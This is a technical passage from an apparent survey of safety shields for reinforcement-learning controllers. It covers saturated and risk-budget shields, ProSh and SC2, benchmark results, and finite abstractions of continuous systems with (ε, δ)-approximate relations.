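There are usually many saturated shields. In the five-state model, a shield can allow the reckless action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The worst case is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p between 0 and 1, so each of these shields is saturated. With p = 1, the shield leaves a controller alone if it is reckless only on the left, and with p = 0 only on the right. Neither is more permissive than the other, and somebody has to choose. (Other designs make the remaining risk budget part of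 the state and let the controller divide it.)

A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every η, but for models with cycles the proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method of computing one. Heck and colleagues therefore approach it step by step, using records of what the controller actually does. The offline version starts from the classical shield and a log of pairs, each consisting of a history and the choice that the controller proposed there. For each pair in turn, it does the following:

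1. It adds the pair to the list of allowed choices, together with the earlier choices needed to reach that history.
2. It computes the highest violation probability of any controller that keeps to the list.
3. If this value is at most η, the pair stays on the list. Otherwise, the procedure removes it.

Step 2 is a backward recursion over histories. For a history h that ends in state s,

V(h) = max{V_min(s), Q(h, d) for every allowed d},

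where Q(h, d) is the average of V over the possible next histories. If the list contains no choice for h, V(h) is V_min(s), because the shield then enforces the safest actions.

The value at the start is the certified bound, and some allowed controller reaches it exactly. For that controller, the bound gap is zero.

In the five-state model, suppose the log contains the reckless choice on the left and then the one on the right. The first raises the worst case to 0.5, and the procedure keeps it. The second would raise the worst case to 1, so the procedure rejects it. If the order were reversed, the shield would allow the choice on the right and reject the one on the left. An early choice that adds a lot of risk can therefore use up the allowance for many later choices that each add little. For every pair in the log, the finished shield makes the same decision as some saturated shield.

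The online version needs no log in advance. It runs the first episode under the classical shield, records the proposed choices, then extends the shield and uses the extended shield in the next episode. A new choice is always blocked the first time, even if the shield will allow it from then on. The limit η applies to each episode separately.

Changing the shield within an episode breaks the guarantee in the five-state model. When a run goes left and the controller proposes the reckless action, the check finds a worst-case violation probability of 0.5, and the shield allows the action at once. When a run goes right, the shield has started from the same list and recorded nothing about the left, so the check finds 0.5 again and the shield allows the reckless action there too. Each shield used is safe by itself, but the overall violation probability is 1, because the shield in force depends on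 which way the run went and no single check covers both branches. Updating between episodes avoids this because the list is fixed before the run branches.

A third, memoryless version decides from the current state alone. It needs less data, since one decision covers every history that ends in the same state, but it must allow a risky action after all of those histories or none of them. In the three-state example, it cannot allow the second risk only after a cautious first step.

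### What the shields gained in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the 15-state corridor and three larger models. A power-management model with 797 states represents a device that should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. Two drone-delivery models, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states, contain obstacles and a zone where the drone may hit other drones. In each model, they used a greedy agent trained for reward alone, the timid agent, and a random agent that picks each available action with equal probability. The limit η was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 in the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2 elsewhere, which gives 36 combinations. Every model has at least one policy that avoids violations entirely, so V_min is 0.

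They built each offline shield from one million steps of the agent's behaviour, and measured permissiveness as the expected share of allowed choices over the first 50 steps. The table shows three of the combinations. "Unused" is η minus the shielded agent's violation probability.

| Shield | Corridor, greedy, η = 0.1: allowed | Unused | Power management, greedy, η = 0.2: allowed | Unused | Smaller drone model, random, η = 0.2: allowed | Unused |
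|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | exceeded by 0.025 | 100% | exceeded by 0.279 | 100% | exceeded by 0.762 |
| classical | 2.0% | 0.100 | 77.1% | 0.200 | 72.2% | 0.200 |
| additive δ-shield | 2.0% | 0.100 | about 100% | exceeded by 0.279 | 83.9% | 0.148 |
| online | 20.4% | 0 | 87.0% | 0.138 | 72.2% | 0.200 |
| offline | 20.2% | 0 | 90.8% | 0.103 | 72.2% | 0.200 |
| memoryless | 2.0% | 0.100 | 92.4% | 0.045 | 81.2% | 0.173 |

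In the corridor, the greedy agent has a violation probability of 0.125 without a shield, only slightly above the limit of 0.1. The online and offline shields lower it to the limit but still block four out of five proposals. This high rate may partly reflect how blocking is measured, since one necessary block can count dozens of times if the agent keeps proposing the same action. Two percent of 50 steps is a single action, which suggests that under the classical shield the agent makes one move and then repeatedly proposes the same blocked action.

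The corridor results also change abruptly with η. At 0.05, the online and offline shields allow no more than the classical one, but at 0.2 the offline shield allows 96.8%. The greedy agent's first risky choice probably uses about 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 rules it out. The random agent spreads its probability over several actions and uses its full 0.05 under the offline shield.

In the power-management model, the additive δ-shield, which has no guarantee and compares differences in risk instead of ratios, blocks almost nothing. The greedy agent's violation probability stays at 0.479 under all three limits, which is about 48 times the limit when that limit is 0.01. Over the whole experiment, the violation probability under this shield exceeded η in 12 of the 36 combinations. The original δ-shield was too strict. With V_min at 0, it allowed no risky choice and behaved like the classical shield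 throughout.

The pessimistic shield was no improvement either, since it allowed the same share of choices as the classical shield in every combination, within simulation error. The optimistic shield mostly allowed all choices. In the larger drone model, with η at 0.01, the random agent under this shield still had a violation probability of 0.785.

Heck and colleagues estimated the values for these two shields and the online shield by simulating 50-step episodes, but calculated most of the others exactly, with no step limit, so the two kinds of figure are not quite comparable. In the smaller drone model, for example, the optimistic shield allowed almost all of the random agent's actions, yet the simulated violation probability was 0.269, while the exact figure for the same agent without a shield was 0.962. This is probably because the simulation missed violations after step 50. The online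 shield's true violation probability may also be higher than reported, though never above η, and its unused share smaller than the 0.138 in the table.

The offline shield used all of η, to three decimal places, in 15 of the 36 combinations and none of it in nine others. Three of those nine involve the random agent in the smaller drone model, where the offline shield allows exactly the same share of actions as the classical one. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, so a list of permitted histories rarely applies to its next run. The memoryless shield avoids this problem. It raises the share of allowed actions by nine percentage points at η = 0.2, though it still leaves most of the allowance unused, and it doesn't raise the share at η = 0.01.

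The impossibility theorem does not explain all of this slack. The timid agent in the power-management model has a violation probability of 0.063 without a shield, so at η = 0.2 it needs no correction. The memoryless shield lets it run almost unchanged. Even after a million steps of data, the offline shield blocks about 2% of the agent's actions and pushes its violation probability to zero. A safe shield need not block any of this agent's actions, so the offline shield's interference must come from learning each history separately.

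Using more of η does not always let a shield allow more actions either. In the larger drone model, with the greedy agent and η at 0.2, the offline shield uses the full 0.2 and allows 74.3% of the actions. The additive δ-shield happens to stay within the limit, at 0.139, and allows 91.5%. The offline procedure accepts choices in the order they appear in the log, so a few early choices may have used up much of η. Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield as a filter at the beginning to keep such choices from entering the list too early.

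Computing time was a smaller obstacle. With 50-step episodes, even the online shield made at least 700 decisions per second on one processor core. A motor controlled every 0.02 seconds needs 50 per second. Longer episodes slow the shield because it has to store and check longer histories. With 200 steps in the smaller drone model, it made about 300 decisions per second.

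## Letting the controller divide a risk budget

A shield can make the controller commit itself before chance selects the branch, since a run doesn't show what the controller would have done on the other branches. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses this idea to build a shield for finite MDPs. The controller has a risk budget, the largest violation probability it may still cause. At every step, it specifies how much budget each possible next state will receive.

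### The budget as part of the state

A state of the enlarged model is a pair (s, b), where s is a state of the original MDP and b is the remaining budget. The run starts with b = η. In (s, b), the controller chooses a probability distribution d over the actions and a budget α(s′) for every state s′ that may come next. The shield allows this choice if

α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′, and

Σ d(a) · P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ b, where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′.

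Here β(s′) is an upper bound on V_min(s′). The first condition rules out budgets that no policy could meet, and it forces the budget of a bad state to be 1. The second requires that the next budgets not exceed the current one on average. When the system reaches s′, the new state-budget pair is (s′, α(s′)). There is no deadline, so a violation counts whenever it occurs.

A neural network needs a fixed list of options, but the set of allowed distributions changes with the budget. The controller therefore outputs a preferred action and a second action. If the preferred action fits the budget, the machine executes it. If only the second fits, the shield chooses randomly between the two, giving the preferred action the largest probability the budget allows. Suppose the budget b is 0.1, and the next budgets average 0.3 after the preferred action and 0.05 after the second. The preferred action gets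 probability 0.2, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1.

### One budget for two branches

In the earlier five-state model, chance picks the left or the right side with equal probability, and the controller is then careful or reckless. V_min is 0 on both sides, so each side may receive any budget from 0 to 1. With η = 0.5, the second condition becomes 0.5 · b_left + 0.5 · b_right ≤ 0.5, so the two budgets can total at most 1.

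On the left, the reckless action leads to a state that needs a budget of 1, and the careful action leads to one that needs none, so the controller may take the reckless action there with probability up to b_left. The right side works the same way. Suppose the reckless action earns a reward of 10 on the left and 4 on the right, and the careful action earns nothing.

| Budget on the left | Budget on the right | Highest violation probability | Highest expected reward |
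|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | not allowed | not allowed |

With the first split, a run that goes left has a budget of 1, twice η, so it may violate the specification with certainty. It has this budget only because the controller assigned the right branch a budget of 0 before the random outcome was known. A run that goes right cannot recover any of the budget, so the expected budget over both branches stays at 0.5.

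Each split that adds up to 1 corresponds to one of the saturated shields that Heck and colleagues describe for this model, but here the learner can use the reward to find the best split, which is 1 and 0.

The impossibility theorem still holds, because it concerns a shield that receives only the history and an arbitrary controller's proposed choice. Suppose an engineer buys a finished controller that is reckless only on the right. It is safe, but it declares no budgets. If the engineer adds a fixed split of 1 and 0, the shield blocks the reckless action on the right. To find the correct split, the engineer would have to calculate the violation probability from each next state, which amounts to verifying the controller.

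The controller must therefore learn with the budget or be adapted to it afterwards, which makes the method a poor fit for a black-box controller from a supplier. Heck and colleagues contrast shielding, which works with any policy, with methods that train a policy together with a certificate of its safety. The declared budgets are close to such a certificate.

### A bound that errs upwards

The usual way to compute V_min is value iteration. It starts with 0 for every safe state and repeats the backward recursion until the values hardly change. These values approach V_min from below, so stopping early makes the system look safer than it is.

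The error can be very large. Suppose a state has only one action, which causes a violation with probability 0.001, ends the run safely with probability 0.001, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The two endings are equally likely, so V_min is 0.5. The first two rounds of value iteration give 0.001 and 0.001998. A program that stops once the change falls below 0.001 would report a risk of about 0.002 after the second round.

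Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also computes a sequence of values from above and stops when the two sequences are at most ε apart. The upper values serve as β. One step of the recursion must not increase β in any state, which ensures that the controller always has an action that fits its budget b. It can take the action with the lowest average β over next states and give each next state s′ the budget β(s′), because that average is at most β(s), which is at most b.

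### Safety and optimality

By the safety theorem, every policy whose choices depend only on the pair (s, b) has a violation probability of at most η from the start. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Within zero steps, a run in a safe state has violation probability 0, which is no more than its budget. If the violation probability within n steps never exceeds the budget, then within n + 1 steps it is at most the average of the next budgets, which the second condition keeps at or below b. The bound therefore holds for every n, and so for a run of any length.

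The proof does not depend on how well the controller has learned, so the guarantee also covers an untrained network. The same induction works if training changes the controller during an episode, because the run's budget carries over.

Training that meets the safety guarantee can still contain violations. In one experiment, training lasts 25,000 steps, in episodes of at most 100 steps, with η set to 0.05. There are therefore at least 250 episodes, and over 250 episodes the guarantee allows an average of 12.5 violations. A designer who cannot tolerate a single crash in training needs a much smaller η or a simulator.

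The optimality theorem shows that if β equals V_min exactly, the best policy in the enlarged model earns as much reward as the best safy policy in the original, even if that safe policy uses the whole history and random choices. This holds because, for any safe policy, each next state can be given a budget equal to the policy's own violation probability from there. These budgets average to the current violation probability, so the shield allows every choice the policy makes.

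In practice β lies slightly above V_min. The best attainable reward approaches the optimum as β approaches V_min, provided that some policy has a violation probability strictly below η (Slater's condition). If V_min and η were both 0.1 in the starting state, this condition would fail, and a β of 0.1001 there would leave the shield with no valid starting budget, even though a safe policy exists.

Both theorems assume a finite MDP whose safety-relevant transition probabilities are known. The optimality theorem also assumes a discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less. It does not quantify the reward lost at a given ε or guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy. But it does remove the obstacle described in the previous section, because any level of performance that a safe policy could reach on a known finite model is still possible with this shield.

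### Six benchmark tasks

The experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | States | η | Longest episode, in steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
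| PAC-MAN | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the controller must keep a buffer from emptying but may use the fast filling rate at most 20 times. In the next four tasks, a robot with unreliable steering crosses a grid with bombs or lava to reach a goal worth 1 point. In PAC-MAN, the controller collects coins while avoiding one ghost.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that the shielded learner stayed within η throughout training in all six tasks. It reached a reward of 1 or nearly 1 in both colour-bomb tasks and both bridge tasks. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where the unshielded learner heads straight for the goal, ignoring the lava, while the shielded one has to find the bridge or a detour.

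Two established methods for constrained learning did much worse. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts an adjustable penalty for violations from the reward, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every task. Very small limits might put these methods at a disadvantage, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated the comparison with η at 0.5, using three runs instead of ten. CPO then found the optimum in the small colour-bomb task and in media streaming, though much later than the shielded learner. In the larger colour-bomb task and both bridge tasks, neither method converged within a million steps.

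These results support the safety theorem better than they test the division of risk. A robot that can collect nearly the full reward at almost no risk gains little from dividing the risk well. In media streaming, the controller decides how often to use the fast rate, so it can use all 20 occasions without any risk, and an η of 0.001 adds almost nothing. A better test would let risk increase the reward on some branches but not on others, as in the two-branch example.

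### The linear programme

Linear programming can solve constrained problems of this kind exactly. For runs that eventually end, with neither rewards nor violations discounted, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the controller takes action a in state s. The programme finds the values of x(s, a) that maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), where r(s, a) is the reward. For every state in which the run continues, departures must equal arrivals on average, counting the start of the run as an arrival. The expected number of arrivals in bad states must be at most η. If a run ends at its first violation, this expected number is the violation probability. The best policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

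In the two-branch example, let x_left and x_right be the probabilities that a run ends with the reckless action on the left and on the right. The programme maximises 10 · x_left + 4 · x_right, with each probability at most 0.5 and their sum at most 0.5. The solution is x_left = 0.5 and x_right = 0, which gives an expected reward of 5, the same as budgets of 1 and 0.

The programme's running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be very large because the programme must include everything that affects reward or safety. In PAC-MAN, each coin doubles the number of states. The risk-budget method computes β from only the positions and directions of the player and the ghost, so only the learner has to account for the coins. The method also works better when the reward is discounted and violations are not, because the best policy may then need memory, which the budget supplies.

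In return, the risk-budget method gives up exactness, because the budget can take infinitely many values and PPO only searches for a good policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not compare it with a linear programme. For the small colour-bomb grid, which has 81 states and four actions, the programme would have about 324 variables, ignoring the limit on episode length. Solving it would show how close the shielded learner comes to the optimum.

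### ProSh: a learned estimate in place of β

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) drops the assumption that the model is known. Its algorithm, ProSh, limits the expected discounted cost of a run, in which a cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. If a violation costs 1 and γ is 1, the expected discounted cost equals the violation probability. With γ at 0.99, a violation after 100 steps adds only 0.37, so a limit on the discounted cost is weaker than the same limit on the violation probability.

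A neural network called the backup critic replaces β and estimates the lowest expected cost attainable after each action in each state. The controller proposes a distribution over actions and declares a budget for each action, and the shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate. If the average budget then exceeds the limit, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action the critic rates safest to bring the average back within the limit. If the remaining budget is below the estimated minimum, the machine executes only the safest action.

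Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The expected cost is then at most

b₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where b₀ is the starting budget, which must be at least about the critic's estimate of the minimum cost. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the second term is 2. If the only cost is a single violation of cost 1, such a bound is useless. For a cost limit of 10, which four of the six experiments use, an error of 0.05 doubles the bound. Designers can start with a smaller budget to compensate, but they would need to know Δ, and measuring it requires the true minimum costs. In some settings, such as exact learning on a finite table with enough exploration, Δ is known to tend to zero. This does not reveal how large it is at any moment in training.

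The theory shows that ProSh can approach the optimum only in deterministic environments. Without a model, the controller cannot identify the possible next states, so it declares one budget per action. Each next state receives its own estimated minimum plus the same surplus. In the two-branch example, both branches get 0.5 and the expected reward is 3.5 instead of 5. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one next state, so the budget does not need to be divided. For stochastic environments, the ProSh paper suggests learning how much each next state would gain from extra risk.

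The experiments tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. In two tasks that limit a robot's speed, ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout. In two where a robot circles inside a boundary, it stayed below the limit after a few steps. In the two where a robot must reach a goal past hazards, the average cost was below the limit, but individual runs sometimes exceeded it. PPO-Saute, a method that deducts the costs a run has actually incurred from that run's allowance, was safe in all six tasks. It earned very little reward in the two goal tasks, but more than ProSh in one of the speed tasks. This kind of accounting aims to keep each run within the limit. In the two-branch example, it would forbid the reckless action altogether, because one violation costs 1 and the limit is 0.5.

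### Rules about the controller's own future risk

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a paper from the KR 2026 conference on knowledge representation, return to known finite models and extend the method to a wider class of rules. The class is continuing probabilistic computation tree logic (CPCTL), which Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, introduced. A CPCTL formula describes a state and has one of four forms:

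- a label, such as "unsafe", or the constant "true" or "false";
- the negation of a label;
- two CPCTL formulas joined by "and";
- P≥p(φ), which means that the runs from this state satisfy φ with probability at least p.

The condition φ always has the form Φ₁ W (Φ₁ and Φ₂), where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are themselves CPCTL formulas. It requires Φ₁ to hold forever, or up to and including a step at which Φ₂ also holds. If Φ₂ is "false", the condition is G Φ₁.

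CPCTL therefore covers avoidance of bad states, and combinations of several avoidance rules with a separate limit for each. It excludes rules that require something to happen eventually. It also excludes "or", the "next" operator and the general weak until, because Ohlmann and colleagues know of no complete algorithm for the full safe fragment of the logic, which includes all three. The general weak until allows Φ₁ to fail already at the step where Φ₂ first holds, so "drive slowly until docked" is a CPCTL condition only if the robot must still be slow at the moment of docking.

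What CPCTL adds to avoidance is nesting. The experiments use the formula

P≥0.9(G P≥0.6(G not unsafe)).

The rule requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the run never enters a situation from which the violation probability exceeds 0.4. A violation is such a situation, so the rule also limits the overall violation probability to 0.1. An automaton that reads the run cannot check this rule, because the violation probability from each situation depends on what the controller would do later.

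The controller that is best at avoiding bad states may still break a nested rule. Ohlmann and colleagues construct an MDP and such a rule with both limits at 7/12. The safest policy avoids the bad states with probability 3/4, but it breaks the rule because it keeps to acceptable situations with probability only 1/2. Another policy avoids the bad states with probability 2/3 and satisfies the rule. A safety advisor would therefore be an unreliable fallback for such rules.

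In SC2, the state records a promised probability for each condition φ in the formula, and whether each part of the formula must hold. For avoidance, the promise is one minus the risk budget. While a condition is undecided, the average promise over the next states must be at least the current promise. The shield applies this test to the whole distribution over actions, so an action that would break a promise if the controller always took it may pass as a small part of a mixture. If the network proposes a distribution or promises that fail the test, the shield blends the proposal with a choice known to be allowed.

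A single number β(s) is no longer enough, because lowering one risk may raise another. The algorithm instead computes a set of achievable combinations of promises for each state. Every shielded policy satisfies the rule, even during training, if the controller can always keep any combination in the set by moving to other combinations in it. The optimality theorem also requires the set to contain every achievable combination. A smaller set is still safe but may exclude the best controller.

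The experiments cover media streaming, colour bomb and two sizes of PAC-MAN, the larger with over 100,000 states. The outer limit is 0.5 or 0.9, and the inner limit is 0.6. SC2's designers plot only the reward during training and rely on the theorem for safety. They compare results for the two outer limits but not with another method, since they know of none that optimises reward under such rules with a guarantee. The experiments show that the construction runs on models of this size, but not how much of the permitted risk the learned controllers use.

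## Replacing a continuous system by a finite model

The shields for finite MDPs are computed state by state, which is impossible for a motor because its speed and current can take infinitely many values. Engineers therefore run the backward recursion on a finite abstraction, prove how far the result can be from the true value for the real motor, and include this maximum error in the certified bound.

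### From a motor to 1,601 states

For the DC motor, Zhong and colleagues start with the region the rule initially allows, the wide band of speeds with currents from 0 to 2.4. They divide it into 40 × 40 equal cells and represent each cell by its centre. One more state represents everything outside the region, and a run that enters it never leaves. They also divide the voltage range, from 0 to 9, into 40 pieces. The probability of moving from one cell to another at a given voltage is the probability that a motor starting at the centre of the first cell lands anywhere in the second.

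The real motor is almost never at the centre of a cell. An older method handles this error by comparing the transition probabilities from different points in a cell and adding up the differences over the horizon. This gives a number e, and the probability of satisfying the rule on the real system is within e of the probability on the finite model. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, calculated e for a quadrotor that has to stay within a distance of 0.7 from a ground vehicle for one minute. With cells 0.02 wide, e was about 35,860. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this bound gives no information. Cells small enough for a reasonable e would need a transition table of about 2 × 10¹⁹ gigabytes.

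The motor shows how such numbers can arise. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but a cell is nearly 0.08 wide in speed. If two motors start at opposite edges of a cell and receive the same voltage, their expected next speeds are about 0.05 apart. This is five standard deviations, so the distributions of their next speeds hardly overlap. A method that compares distributions therefore treats the motors as almost completely different, but a difference of 0.05 in speed matters only near a border set by the rule.

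### Keeping two runs close together

Newer methods limit the distance between the outputs instead. Suppose a cart's position s changes at each step to s + a + w, where a is the input and w is noise. The finite model updates its position ŝ using the same equation and the same noise, but rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 0.2, which causes an error of up to 0.1 at each step.

If the real cart used the finite model's input â unchanged, the mismatch s − ŝ could grow by 0.1 at every step. The engineer therefore adds a correction:

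a = â − 0.5 · (s − ŝ).

The new mismatch is then half the old one plus the new rounding error. If the old mismatch was at most 0.2, the new one is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the mismatch never exceeds 0.2, regardless of the noise.

The formula for a is an interface function. In general, an interface function ν(s, ŝ, â) takes the real state, the finite model's state and the finite model's input, and returns an input for the real machine.

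The (ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic relation generalises the example. It consists of a set R of matched pairs (s, ŝ) that meets three conditions:

- The two starting states match.
- If s and ŝ match, their outputs y and ŷ satisfy ‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ ε.
- If s and ŝ match, then for every input â of the finite model there is a real input a such that the next states match with probability at least 1 − δ.

In symbols, the last condition is P((s′, ŝ′) ∈ R) ≥ 1 − δ, where the probability is taken over a joint distribution of the two next states. Each model has to keep its own transition probabilities, but the engineer may choose how the two next states depend on each other, for example by giving both models the same noise. In the cart example, ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.

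Much the same calculation applies to the motor. The published matrices imply that, at each step, the correction leaves about 57% of the old mismatch and rounding adds at most 0.049 with 40 × 40 cells. The mismatch therefore stays below 0.049 / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.114, which agrees with the published ε of 0.1138. The noise is the same in both models and cancels out of the mismatch, so δ can be 0.

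The correction uses part of the quadrotor's control range. The quadrotor accepts inputs from −0.25 to 0.25, but Zhong and colleagues limit the finite model to −0.12 to 0.12 so that the corrected input always stays within the real limits. They therefore compute the safety advisor using less than half the real control range. Neither ε nor δ includes this loss, although it can raise the lowest violation probability that the calculation finds.

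When the safety advisor drives, it runs the finite model alongside the real machine. At each step it updates ŝ from the measured state, looks up the best input for ŝ, the automaton state and the time left, and translates this input with the interface function. (A supervisor must also check that the learned controller's inputs preserve the match.)

### The robust recursion

The recursion on the product model now needs two allowances, one for a broken match and one for the distance ε between the outputs. Suppose the automaton is in state q and the finite model moves to ŝ′. The real output may be anywhere within ε of the finite model's output, so it may carry a different label. Write Q_ε(ŝ′, q) for the set of automaton states that could follow q. The starting values, and the value 1 for every q in F, stay as before. For a bad-prefix automaton and any other q, Zhong and colleagues compute

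Vₙ₊₁(ŝ, q) = the minimum over inputs â of δ + (1 − δ) · Σ P̂(ŝ′ | ŝ, â) · max Vₙ(ŝ′, q′).

The sum runs over all next states ŝ′ of the finite model, and the maximum over all q′ in Q_ε(ŝ′, q). The value of the first pair with H steps left is the certified bound for the safety advisor.

For a good-prefix automaton, the recursion starts from the same values and gives a lower limit W on the probability of satisfying the rule:

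Wₙ₊₁(ŝ, q) = the maximum over inputs â of (1 − δ) · Σ P̂(ŝ′ | ŝ, â) · min Wₙ(ŝ′, q′).

The certified bound on the violation probability is then 1 minus the value of the first pair.

Suppose the motor must stay in the middle band and has one step left. With the best voltage, the finite model lands well inside the band with probability 0.9, inside the band but within ε of its border with probability 0.08, and outside the band with probability 0.02. The violation probability on the finite model is therefore 0.02. The robust recursion also counts the border cells as violations, which raises it to 0.10. If δ is 0.01, the result is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109, more than five times the finite model's 0.02.

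Much of this increase comes from doing the calculation in advance. The recursion has to use the worst possible state because it is computed before the output exists, whereas during operation the automaton reads the actual output and its state is known.

### What δ costs

The recursion treats every broken match as a violation, even though the real system may be far from danger. Even if the abstraction is otherwise perfect and the system never breaks the rule, the certified probability of satisfying a safety rule over H steps is only (1 − δ)ᴴ. If δ is 0.01, this is 0.904 over 10 steps and 0.366 over 100. For co-safe rules, this loss of probability stops growing once the run has produced a good prefix.

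Over the motor's 21,000 steps, its η allows a δ of at most about 5 in 100 million. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem by setting δ to 0.

If normally distributed noise does not cancel, δ cannot be 0, but a modest increase in ε can make it very small. The designer chooses a limit on the noise, makes ε large enough to cover all noise within that limit, and sets δ to the probability of exceeding it. For a single normal variable, a δ of 0.01 requires a limit of about 2.6 standard deviations, and a δ of 5 in 100 million requires about 5.5. Reducing δ by a factor of 200,000 therefore only roughly doubles the part of ε that comes from noise. For long horizons, a slightly larger ε is usually the better choice.

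### What ε costs near a border

A larger ε widens the strip along each border where the recursion uses the worst-case label. For the motor, ε is 0.1138 and the middle band extends 0.785 to either side of its centre, so the recursion counts roughly the outer 14% of the band as a violation.

The strip can take up most of a small target. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, an output must come within 0.3 of zero and ε is 0.2466, so only finite-model outputs within about 0.05 of zero count as certain to be in the target.

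The recursion also uses the worst automaton state at every step. If a system stays just inside a boundary, its real output may be on the safe side every time, but the calculation places it on the wrong side at the first step where that is possible.

If ε is 0, matched states have equal outputs and so carry the same label. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (2017) covers this case and proves that joining both models to the same automaton preserves the relation. The only remaining loss then comes from δ. But a grid with centre points normally makes ε positive, because rounding changes the output.

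### A finer grid

Smaller cells reduce the rounding error and therefore ε. Zhong and colleagues tested six grids for the motor, with 10,000 simulated runs on each. The table also shows how much of the middle band the recursion counts as a violation, calculated from ε.

| Cells | States | ε | Share of the middle band lost | Supervisor's time per step, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 101 | 0.5021 | 64% | 0.2388 |
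| 20 × 20 | 401 | 0.2297 | 29% | 0.2579 |
| 30 × 30 | 901 | 0.1518 | 19% | 0.3174 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,601 | 0.1138 | 14% | 0.3763 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,501 | 0.0911 | 12% | 0.4431 |
| 60 × 60 | 3,601 | 0.0759 | 10% | 0.5041 |

The certified bound falls as the grid becomes finer. Zhong and colleagues plot it as contours over the starting states without tabulating it, but the shrinking strip suggests the first refinements help most. Going from 10 to 20 cells per side recovers about 35% of the middle band, while going from 50 to 60 recovers only 2%.

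The supervisor has 20 milliseconds per step, which is ample even for the finest grid, so memory limits the grid size before time does. Halving ε requires about four times as many states. The transition table has an entry for every pair of states and every input, so it becomes about sixteen times larger. At 8 bytes per entry and with 40 inputs, a full table would take about 3 megabytes for the 10 × 10 grid and 4 gigabytes for the 60 × 60 grid. With three state variables, halving the cell width multiplies the number of states by eight and the size of the table by 64.

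### Leaving out whole variables

A designer can save far more memory by removing variables before dividing the rest into cells. In the two-car example, the variables are the distance between the cars and the speed of each car. With 100 cells for each of these three variables, the finite model has a million states, and its transition table needs about 149,000 gigabytes. Zhong and colleagues first build a reduced-order model with a single variable that stands for the distance. Dividing that variable into 100 cells gives 101 states, including one for all values outside the cells, and the table takes 1.55 megabytes.

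The relation still connects this small model to the full one, but the match is looser. Rounding the distance to the centre of a cell causes an error of at most 0.05, whereas ε is 0.7984, so most of the mismatch comes from the missing speeds and from how differently the two models respond to their inputs. The cars must reach a distance between 0 and 3 and stay there for a while. With ε near 0.8, only finite-model distances between about 0.8 and 2.2, less than half of this range, guarantee that the full model's distance is within it.

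The noise no longer cancels either, because in the full model it acts mostly on the speed of the leading car, which the reduced model leaves out. Zhong and colleagues set δ to 0.01. If a run needs all eight available steps to fulfil the rule, δ alone accounts for 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 0.077, of an η of 0.1. Over the motor's 21,000 steps, the same δ would make the guarantee useless.

Such a reduction is possible only if the control input can cancel the part of the motion that the smaller model cannot represent. The designer has to keep in the model any variable that strongly affects the output but that no input can steer.

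Zhong and colleagues reduce another system from three variables to one, which shrinks the table from 4.65 billion gigabytes to 19 megabytes. They report that the system satisfies its specification for 20 steps with a probability of at least 99.90%. But with the printed δ of 0.001, the recursion gives a guarantee of at most 0.999²⁰, or about 98.0%. The reported figure equals 1 − δ, the guarantee for a single step, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.

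### Why one recursion is tighter than another

Haesaert and Soudjani had already published a robust recursion for co-safe rules in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018). Zhong and colleagues prove that, without adversarial disturbances, their recursion gives a satisfaction probability at least as high as the earlier one does for the same finite model and policy.

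The improvement comes from Zhong and colleagues' requirement that the match survive with probability at least 1 − δ for each next state of the finite model separately. Every next state then keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ of its value, so the recursion can count all the next states, where the earlier one counts only some of them. If δ bounded only the overall probability of a broken match, all the failures could occur in the next states with the best prospects, and the expected probability of success could drop by the full δ. According to Zhong and colleagues, the stricter condition adds no restriction in practice, because the known methods for constructing the relation already enforce it.

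If the expected probability of success is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, subtracting δ gives 0.4, while multiplying by 1 − δ gives 0.45. The difference builds up over time. If a run would otherwise be certain to fulfil its rule after exactly ten steps, repeated subtraction gives 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, while repeated multiplication gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

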